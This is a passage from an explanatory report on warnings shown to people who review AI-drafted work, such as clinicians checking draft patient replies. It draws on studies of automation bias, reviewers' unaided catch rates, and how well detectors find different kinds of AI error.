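# Pre-submission warnings for people who review AI outputs

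## What is a pre-submission warning, and what would it mean for one to work?

A pre-submission warning is a message about a possible error that a person sees just before accepting a piece of work. Such warnings matter for AI because people review much of its output before it takes effect. For example, a clinician approves a reply that a language model drafted, a lawyer signs a brief, or a programmer merges a patch. The EU's AI Act requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas, but as Vicente and Matute point out in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), current legislation does not define adequate supervision.

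A pre-submission warning is meant to improve the reviewer's last look before submitting, without changing the AI system or hiring a second reviewer. It works if fewer errors get past the reviewer with it than without it.

### From draft to sent reply

Suppose a patient messages a clinic to ask about a blood-pressure tablet. The patient's record lists the dose as 5 mg a day. A language model drafts a friendly, fluent reply that gives the dose as 10 mg. A clinician has the draft open and is about to send it.

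Clinics already work roughly like this. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a portal that drafted replies to incoming messages and let providers start from the draft or write their own. The study followed more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, and many of the live pilots used GPT-4. It reports that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. AI medication advice can contain wrong numbers. In *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, the chatbot Doubao advised a gap of two hours between an HIV drug and antacids, which looks plausible, but clinical guidelines require four.

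The model introduces the wrong dose when it writes the draft. In 2024, Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reported that 7% of GPT-4 drafts would be unsafe if nobody edited them. Models have improved a lot since, but Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) still describes errors and unnecessary details that give physicians more editing to do.

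Next, a detector may examine the draft and decide whether a warning should appear. The detector can be a rule, a second model or a person. A rule that compares every dose in a draft with the patient's medication list would catch the 10 mg. Detectors can fail by missing real errors or by flagging correct text. Recall, the share of real errors that the detector flags, measures the first kind of failure, and precision, the share of flags that mark a real error, measures the second.

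Some errors leave nothing to flag, so a warning can't catch them. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated AI flags on US food-assistance cases. The simulation assumes that AI can find a mistyped wage, because the pay stub is in the file, but can't find income from a job the applicant never disclosed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found the same limit in an experiment that planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions.

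If a flag appears, the clinician has to notice it. Hospital staff see so many pop-ups that they barely notice many of them. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues timed 25,965 drug-interaction alerts and found the median alert stayed on screen for eight seconds before someone dismissed it. That may be enough for a doctor who already knows the interaction, but it leaves little time to open a record and look something up.

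The next step is the check itself, comparing the 10 mg with the record. The clinician can skip it, or do it and still miss the discrepancy. Human-factors researchers call the second case "looking but not seeing". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) discusses this case, in which some people consult all the information they need and still follow the machine's mistake.

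After finding the error, the clinician still has to replace every occurrence of the wrong value with the right one before submitting. These edits can introduce new mistakes, and nothing will flag them unless the detector runs again on the final text.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this chain. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to succeed, the overseer must be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. If a clinician suspects the dose is wrong but has no access to the medication list, monitoring fails because the information is unavailable, however carefully the clinician reads.

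Small losses at each step add up. A reviewer who notices 95% of correct flags, properly checks 90% of those, and repairs 94% of the errors this confirms will fix about 80% of the errors the detector flagged.

### Kinds of warning

The clinician's screen could carry four different sorts of warning.

A general notice is the same line above every draft, such as "AI-generated, may contain mistakes". It gives no hint of where or when to look. Vicente and Matute tested messages of this kind, shown before a simulated diagnosis task.

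A flag marks a particular output, passage or field that a detector classifies as suspect. In the example, the portal might underline "10 mg" and show the record's "5 mg" beside it.

An interruptive alert stops the work until the reviewer responds, even if only by clicking "OK". *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* defines it as a pop-up that requires action or acknowledgment, and cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts.

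A hard stop disables the send button until the clinician changes the dose or justifies an override. The medical literature uses the term inconsistently. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve it for alerts that prevent the action altogether or allow it only when a third party overrides them. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies it to any alert that a prescriber must respond to before continuing, which is hardly more than an interruptive alert. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses it for alerts that require the user to take some significant action first, such as calling a pharmacist. Two studies of "hard stops" may therefore have tested quite different alerts.

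These categories overlap because "general notice" and "flag" describe what the message refers to, while "interruptive alert" and "hard stop" describe what the reviewer must do about it. A designer can put a general notice in a pop-up, or a precise flag in the margin where the reviewer doesn't have to click on it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation research and is much older than language models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes the usual definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias persists with newer systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were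 less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

A commission error is accepting something wrong that the system proposed. The clinician sends 10 mg because the draft has 10 mg. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a radiology case in which even very experienced readers' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a simulated AI system suggested the wrong category.

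An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not point it out. Suppose the clinic has had a dose checker for a year and it usually works. It doesn't flag this draft, so the clinician assumes the draft is fine and the 10 mg goes out. *Automation*, an early study of decision aids, compared the same events with and without an aid and concluded that such errors come from having the aid rather than from general complacency.

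A clinic that uses warnings has two automated systems, the drafter and the detector, and a reviewer can rely too much on either. A false alarm can also cause a commission error if the clinician changes a dose that was correct.

Lyell and colleagues measured both errors in people using a detector. They had 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Each case contained one drug that was plainly unsafe for that patient. The experimenters scripted the alerts and used no AI model.

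With no alerts, the students missed the unsafe drug in 49.1% of cases. With a correct alert, they still prescribed it in 8.3%. When the alert appeared on a safe drug instead of the unsafe one, they missed the unsafe drug in 77.8% of cases and withheld the safe one in 64.3%. Because the missing alert and the false alarm always came together, the results don't show whether students relied on the absence of an alert or were distracted by the wrong one. The students had been told beforehand that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

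Legal writing uses "error of commission" and "error of omission" to describe what is wrong with a document, whereas the human-factors terms describe what the reviewer did. In *From Process to Evidence*, an error of commission is a mistake present in the AI's text, such as a fabricated citation, and an error of omission is something the text leaves out, such as a controlling authority.

### Counting the errors that escape

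The outcome to measure is escaped errors, which are errors still in the output after the reviewer has accepted it. Trust and satisfaction are easier to measure, but a warning can make reviewers more sceptical of the AI without making them better at finding its mistakes. Review speed can be an actively misleading measure of whether a warning works.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues for measuring time saved together with "escaped defects", the errors left in finished work, which an auditor counts blind, both with the tool and without it. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who trusts the AI too much finishes sooner and lets more errors through, so measuring time alone would count that as an improvement. A small experiment fits this, though the reviewer was a language model, checking AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafter erred ten times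 less often than it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as reducing both the likelihood and severity of harm. Letting an overdose through review is worse than letting a typo through, so a count of missed errors is most informative when the errors are all of one kind.

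The arithmetic is short. Let $N$ be the number of outputs and $p$ the share that contain an error, with one error each to keep things simple. The catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer notices and correctly repairs or rejects. Call it $d_0$ when there are no warnings. The number of escaped errors is then

$$N p (1 - d_0).$$

With warnings, the detector divides the errors into two groups. It flags a share $r$ of them, its recall, and the reviewer catches those at a rate $d_1$. It misses the remaining $1 - r$, and the reviewer catches those at a rate $u$. The number of escaped errors becomes

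$$N p \,[\, r(1 - d_1) + (1 - r)(1 - u) \,].$$

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts (5%) contain one error each, and that $r = 0.7$, $d_0 = 0.4$, $d_1 = 0.8$ and $u = 0.4$.

| | Errors | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without warnings | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| With warnings, flagged | 35 | 28 | 7 |
| With warnings, unflagged | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| With warnings, total | 50 | 34 | 16 |

Warnings cut the number of escaped errors from 30 to 16, a reduction of a little under half. The detector never flagged nine of those 16, so a reviewer who acted perfectly on every flag would still let them through.

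The inputs are illustrative, but they are fairly close to what people have observed. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, evaluators found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the model's responses, and clinicians appeared not to act on 42% of it. Litvak's best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst found 30. If recall were 0.3 and the rest of the example stayed the same, 24 errors would escape instead of 16. Chohlas-Wood also has reviewers correcting 80% of the real errors they check, the same as $d_1$ here, but that figure is an assumption too.

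The formula does not include false alarms. If the detector also flags 10% of the 950 correct drafts, it produces 95 false alarms alongside its 35 true flags. Its precision is then 35 out of 130, or 27%, so a clinician who opens the record at every flag will find nothing wrong nearly three times out of four. Precision is this low because correct drafts far outnumber wrong ones. To reach the 80% precision that Chohlas-Wood assumes, the detector in this example would have to flag fewer than 1% of correct drafts.

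Low precision is already a practical problem. *PremiseCheck* (2026) simulates flags on peer-review comments, 4.8% of which contain a factual error. When its method flags the 5% of comments it ranks as most suspicious, those comments contain errors two to three times as often as randomly chosen ones, so precision is roughly 10% to 14%. Having GPT-5.5 judge each comment as a whole did little better than random flagging.

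The example also holds $u$ at 0.4, which assumes that warnings don't change how people treat unflagged drafts. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students' catch rate on the unsafe drug fell from about 51% with no alerts to 22% when the alert appeared in the wrong place. A large enough fall in $u$ would cancel the gain on flagged errors. Some gap between $u$ and $d_0$ could arise even if reviewers' behaviour didn't change, because a detector that finds the easy errors leaves the hard ones unflagged. The formula also leaves out any new errors that reviewers create by acting on false alarms, which an audit of the finished work would pick up.

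The calculation is simpler for a general notice, which has no detector and therefore no recall. The notice can help only by raising the catch rate across all outputs.

This report uses evidence from ballots and data-entry forms. A voting machine that returns a wrongly marked ballot, or a form that rejects an impossible date, also warns a person just before submission, and researchers have studied these warnings on a much larger scale than warnings on AI outputs. However, voters and people filling in forms are usually checking their own work and know what they meant to enter, whereas the clinician is checking a machine's work.

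## How often do reviewers accept AI errors when nothing warns them?

The worked example above assumed that clinicians catch 40% of wrong drafts without a warning. This unaided catch rate, $d_0$, limits how much a warning can help. In studies of people checking automated work, it ranges from about 30% to above 90%, and it can vary almost as much within a single group of reviewers, depending on the kind of error.

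### Checking figures against a table

The largest direct measurement comes from the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid US crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed an emissions table and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". Workers marked the claim correct or incorrect. ("Scope" separates a company's direct emissions from those of the electricity it buys and those elsewhere in its supply chain.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote the claims by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Everyone saw ten tables, and the analysis counts the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

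Workers caught garbled digits 82% of the time and figures from the wrong year or the wrong scope about 77% of the time. But when they had to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure to spot the error, they caught it only 31% of the time, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Weighting the four kinds of error equally gives a $d_0$ of about two thirds, which is much higher than the rate at which workers caught rule errors.

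A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error, so catch rates can mislead unless we also know how often reviewers accept correct outputs. One table in the experiment came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from electricity in two ways. Only 21% of workers accepted it. So on the hard tables, people did worse than a coin toss both at catching errors and at accepting a correct figure, which looks more like not knowing the rules than like trusting AI too much.

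The experiment also tested what happens when rejecting a claim takes more work. Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a claim as wrong. They let more errors through than the other half, which is the result the safety report cited. But they also wrongly changed fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for who the workers were and how long they spent. The extra step seems to have made people less likely to reject any claim, right or wrong.

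Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways, but the pattern held after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

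### Correcting a wrong grade

People might defer to AI in particular, or to any answer that is already on the page. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested these two explanations in a study of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher reviewed one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always three points off, either too harsh for a student who had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, or too lenient for one who had one right and deserved a 2. A list beside the work showed which answers were right, so teachers had to do little more than count them to check the mark.

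A teacher who left the 5 alone would end up three points from the fair grade. These are the average distances after review:

| | Labelled as a colleague's mark | Labelled as an AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Roughly half to two thirds of the planted error remained in the teachers' marks. This can't be converted into a catch rate, because an average of 1.5 points could mean that half of the teachers fixed the mark completely or that all of them moved it halfway. Some of the remaining gap may be deliberate. Several teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or a child's home life when they grade, which a rule of two points per correct answer doesn't allow for.

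The AI label made the gap 22% larger for harsh marks and had no detectable effect for lenient ones. The 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for county, subject and the teachers' backgrounds; the raw averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. By either measure, the label explains a small part of the uncorrected error, since teachers also left much of a colleague's mistake uncorrected. A reviewer who trusted AI no more than people would still miss most of what these teachers missed.

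### Checking what an agent did

Both of those tasks fit on one screen. A reviewer has much more to go through when checking an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that browses the web. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm, who worked from the agent's trace, a record of its steps with screenshots.

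In the first study, people started the agent themselves and supervised it on three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it". These numbers mix the agent's failures with the reviewers', so they are better evidence of how reviewers come to accept errors than of how often they do.

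The second study gave people finished answers, produced with GPT-4o, and three experimental summaries of the agent's trace. Reviewers recognised wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited text summary, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The flowchart showed little besides the process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

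The third study, which used GPT-5, is the cleanest. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Four answers came with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface that linked a checklist to the evidence. Reviewers could use a browser freely, had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, and took nearly four on average. The accuracy figures imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new interface. They therefore caught 13 of 24 each way, a $d_0$ of 54%. With so few judgements, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

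The new interface helped people find errors faster, but it also raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Reviewers tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

### Evidence that reviewers do better

The most encouraging numbers come from medical dictation. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016, long before today's language models. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. An error counted as clinically significant if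 it could plausibly change how someone reads the note. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking tools, cites this fall as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference.

It does, but the two stages of review contributed very unequally.

| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Share of the previous stage's errors removed |
|---|---|---|
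| Speech recognition | 468 | |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 91% |
| After the doctor signed | 21 | 49% |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct the text. The doctors' final review, the step that a pre-submission warning would support, removed about half of the remaining errors, which is close to the result for agents. The doctors had harder errors to find, because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy ones, but they also had the advantage of checking their own words, unlike someone reviewing an AI's draft.

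Clinicians don't seem to approve AI-drafted patient messages automatically, either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live pilot with GPT-4 in which clinicians at first used 17.5% of the drafts. Only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. But a low rate of use doesn't mean that clinicians catch most errors. A clinician can discard a correct draft because it is too long, or change the tone of another and leave a wrong dose in place. As drafts improve, clinicians will presumably send more of them unchanged, and the few that are wrong will go out among more correct ones.

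In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI generally made them more accurate. The rate of automation bias, measured as wrong AI advice overturning a correct first judgement, was 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

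The 7% figure leaves out every case where the expert was wrong to begin with and the AI did nothing to help, and its meaning depends on how often the AI errs, so it doesn't show that experts caught 93% of the AI's errors. If an AI is wrong in one case out of five, for example, and wrong advice overturns a correct judgement in 7% of all cases, then reviewers have abandoned the right answer in 35% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The pathology result does show that experts who have already formed their own view often keep it. But most people reviewing a draft never form one, because the draft is the first thing they see.

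Some experts instead rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Such reviewers are fairly safe from the AI's errors but disregard much of what it gets right. Ignoring good advice can be as harmful as following bad advice. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

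Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm more closely tracked whether its advice was good. This may be due to their training in AI and high-stakes decisions or to West Point's selection of students, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

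### Why the catch rate varies so much

The difficulty of the check explains more than anything else in these studies. The same crowd workers went from 82% to 31% when the error changed from a garbled digit to a misapplied rule. Missing information is harder still because, as O'Kane and colleagues point out, the reviewer has to notice that something isn't there. Thorough checking is also slow. In one simulation they cite, clinicians needed four and a half minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers' check was almost trivial and they still left much of the error in place.

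Skill does not reliably keep reviewers from accepting AI errors, and knowing a subject seems to be separate from being willing to disagree with a machine. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided judgements. But DHInsights reports on experiments in which doctors were no better than lay people at noticing that an AI had misclassified patients. Even very experienced mammography readers follow wrong computer prompts. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, and little or none on the rest, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

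The effect of stakes is harder to assess because they were low in almost all of these experiments. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no difference. That is weak evidence about how a doctor would review when an error could harm a patient. Several people in the agent studies said that they wouldn't check so carefully in everyday life, especially when little depended on the answer, so people may catch a smaller share of errors in routine work than they did in the experiments.

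The rarity of errors in practice points the same way. In these studies, the suggestion was wrong for four of the seven scored tables, half of the agent's answers in the third study were wrong, and every one of the teachers' exercises contained an error, whereas a clinician might see one bad draft in twenty. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In Beck's experiment, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. This seems to contradict the review, but three screens are a very short history compared with months of good drafts. If months of good drafts do make people less careful, $d_0$ will fall as AI systems improve, and laboratory studies with frequent AI errors will overstate it.

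### A working range for $d_0$

In most of the direct evidence, $d_0$ is between 0.3 and 0.8 for one person checking AI output just before accepting it. It is near the top of that range for errors that anyone can see by comparing two numbers, and near the bottom for errors that take knowledge of specialist rules to recognise. About 0.5 is a sensible guess for work with many steps. Values around 0.9 are realistic for trained checkers who have the source in front of them and are paid to go through it. The 0.4 in the worked example is therefore plausible for fairly difficult errors but too low for simple ones.

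The choice strongly affects whether a warning is worth having. In the earlier clinic example, 1,000 drafts contain 50 errors, and the detector flags 35 of them along with 95 correct drafts. Here we assume the best possible response, in which reviewers catch every flagged error and treat unflagged drafts as before.

| $d_0$ | Errors escaping without warnings | Errors escaping with warnings | Errors prevented | Flags per error prevented |
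|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 37 |

When reviewers catch only three in ten errors on their own, the warning prevents about 25 errors, and reviewers see five flags for each error prevented. When they already catch nine in ten, the same detector prevents three or four errors, with 37 flags for each. In that case, the clinic would be better off without the warning if the 95 false alarms led reviewers to spoil just four correct drafts.

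## Which kinds of error can a warning system recognise?

The clinic example assumed that the detector was equally likely to flag any error, with a recall of 0.7. Real detectors find nearly all errors of some kinds and almost none of others, so a warning's value depends heavily on which errors the drafts contain.

### How detectors work

Fixed rules are the simplest detectors. A programmer writes a condition, such as "the dose must be a number", and the software flags any draft that breaks it. Rules take little computing power and give the same result every time, but they find only errors the programmer thought of.

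Other detectors compare the draft with a source. They split the draft into claims, find the part of the record or guideline relevant to each one, and check whether it supports the claim. Checking a dose against a medication list can be a simple lookup. When the source is prose, a language model usually has to make the comparison, and it can misread the source.

A detector can also work without a source by measuring the drafting model's uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, and a low probability for "10" would be a reason to flag the dose. A developer can also ask the model whether its answer is true, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. The detector can also have the model answer the same question several times and flag the answer if the versions differ in meaning.

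But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on trivia and science questions, using four fairly small models such as Llama 3.1-8B. It distinguished between errors that varied across samples and errors that the model repeated in all 15 extra samples. The scores below are the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

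| Detector | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Word probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Sample agreement misses repeated errors almost by definition, because the samples don't disagree. The other two methods don't rely on disagreement, but they also did much worse on repeated errors. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If that pattern continues, these detectors will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

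A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. Adding a probe on a second model improved the detection of repeated errors in every test. A second model can also read the draft and list what looks wrong, and most of the recent measurements are of checkers like this.

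### What it takes to find each kind of error

| Kind of error | Example in the clinic's reply | What the detector needs | Suitable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken format | The dose is blank | A description of the correct format | Fixed rule |
| Impossible value | An appointment on 31 April | Limits on possible values | Fixed rule |
| Plausible but wrong value | 10 mg instead of 5 mg | The right value | Comparison with the record |
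| Unsupported claim | "Your blood test was normal", when there was no test | The whole relevant source | Comparison with the record |
| Right content in the wrong place | The dose of the patient's other tablet | Values linked to their labels | Field-by-field comparison |
| Omission | No mention of a drug the patient must stop taking | The source, and a standard for what matters | Search of the source for missing content |
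| Wrong judgement | Advice to wait a week when the case is urgent | Expertise | A second model, or a rule if experts have written one |

Real drafts contain a mixture of error types. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edits to notes that AI had drafted from recorded consultations. Tests, procedures and other orders featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30% and medications in 27%. These percentages aren't error rates, because some edits add detail or reflect personal preference. One clinician changed the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump BID" to "500 mg BID" (BID means twice a day). A rule listing the drug's usual units could have flagged "pump". Another edit changed "cramping" to "cramping at night", which a detector could have suggested only if it had access to the consultation.

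### Broken formats and impossible values

A rule can find every blank field and every impossible date, such as 31 April, but passing these checks is weak evidence that the content is right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested models on filling in JSON, a standard data format that other software can read. Nearly all the models produced valid JSON, but the best accuracy for the values inside it was 83.0% when the source was text, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio.

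Forcing a model to follow a format can make errors harder to find. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested modes that AI providers offer to guarantee that output fits a template, and found that accuracy sometimes fell. Without the template, a model that struggled with a field could leave it out. A rule can flag a missing field more easily than a wrong value that fits the template.

Language models are a poor replacement for simple rules. He, Gu and colleagues (*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, 2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found 91% of the impossible dates, but only 43% of its flags for this kind of error were right. In one correct sentence about a company's 2025 report, it flagged "2025" as an impossible date. On a small English set covering all kinds of error, the newer GPT-5 found 50% of the errors, and 57% of its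 flags were right. A detection counted as correct only if the model also named the type of error correctly.

An experiment by Beck and colleagues showed that people already catch most garbled digits unaided, so a rule that flags such errors prevents fewer of them than it flags.

### Plausible but wrong values

A mistaken dose of 10 mg breaks no rule, because doctors do prescribe 10 mg. To find this kind of error, a detector needs the correct value, which may be elsewhere in the same document.

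Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested whether models make such comparisons. The study planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to a machine-learning conference, leaving the evidence against each error in place. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Telling them to cross-check numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. These are some of the rates for ordinary reviews of the text alone:

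| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 28% |
| Number contradicted elsewhere in the paper | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

Some errors are visible in the sentence itself, such as calling a result significant at p = 0.08 when the usual cutoff is 0.05. Others, such as a false claim that accuracy falls with depth, show up only when someone compares the sentence with the results. Giving the two models the figures lowered their detection rate, and neither model reliably checked claims about a figure against the figure itself.

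Current frontier models do much better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% of those in the machine-learning papers. Models differed widely when given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

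Running code can help a system find numerical errors. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91% when it could also write and run code. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies of the papers.

Results on real errors are also encouraging. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 errors that human authors had made. The model found 55.2% in a single pass and 89.7% as part of Google's more elaborate reviewing system. The single-pass result is far above the same model's 11.9% on planted errors, so recall on one set of errors may not carry over to another.

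A system can also easily achieve high recall by flagging almost everything. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), the small open model Gemma 3-4B caught 99.7% of the clinical notes that contained an error, but it flagged 98.7% of all the notes. A warning that appears on nearly every note does little to help reviewers tell which ones contain errors.

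### Claims that the source does not support

The most detailed audit of a checker is in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026). GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions without seeing the guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, then checked each claim in its answers against passages from the guidelines. The researchers ran this three times with each of four ways of searching for passages, and audited all 606 times the checker flagged a claim as contradicting the guidelines.

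| What the audit found | Flagged instances |
|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 |
| Checker's own mistake | 235 |
| Claim correct according to another source | 50 |
| Claim based on a different version of the guideline | 37 |

The checker's precision was therefore 47%. The 284 instances came from 59 distinct errors. The most common type, with 25 errors, was a wrong numeric threshold, such as a shifted cutoff for treatment. Another 14 got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong. Only six cited part of a guideline for something it didn't contain. Most of the errors were thus close to the truth, which makes them hard for both a checker and a clinician to spot.

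A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 errors. Combining three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%, at a cost of a few cents per question. These figures leave out errors that the checker never flagged, so a physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The review implied that 3.2% of accepted claims, or about 450, were wrong. The checker flagged 284 wrong claims, so it caught an estimated 39% of all wrong claims, with a plausible range of 23% to 75%.

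Asking a stronger model to confirm each flag helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 agreed with 234 of the checker's 284 correct flags, but also with 113 of its 235 incorrect ones. Showing only the flags that both models supported would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but would have removed 50 correct flags. Incorrect flags also led to new errors, because GPT-5.4 rewrote whatever the checker flagged. These rewrites introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still marked in the final answers.

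Access to the source matters most when the checker's training hasn't covered the subject well. Zubeldia and colleagues built a system that retrieves and reads the papers an author cites. In astrophysics it found 47% of misrepresented citations, while no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning it had no advantage, apparently because the models' training had already covered the literature. Training wouldn't cover a private medical record, so the clinic's detector would need to read it.

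### Right content in the wrong place

If a draft gives a drug's dose as 10 mg, but that is the dose of the patient's other tablet, a checker that searches the record for "10 mg" will find it and may accept the claim.

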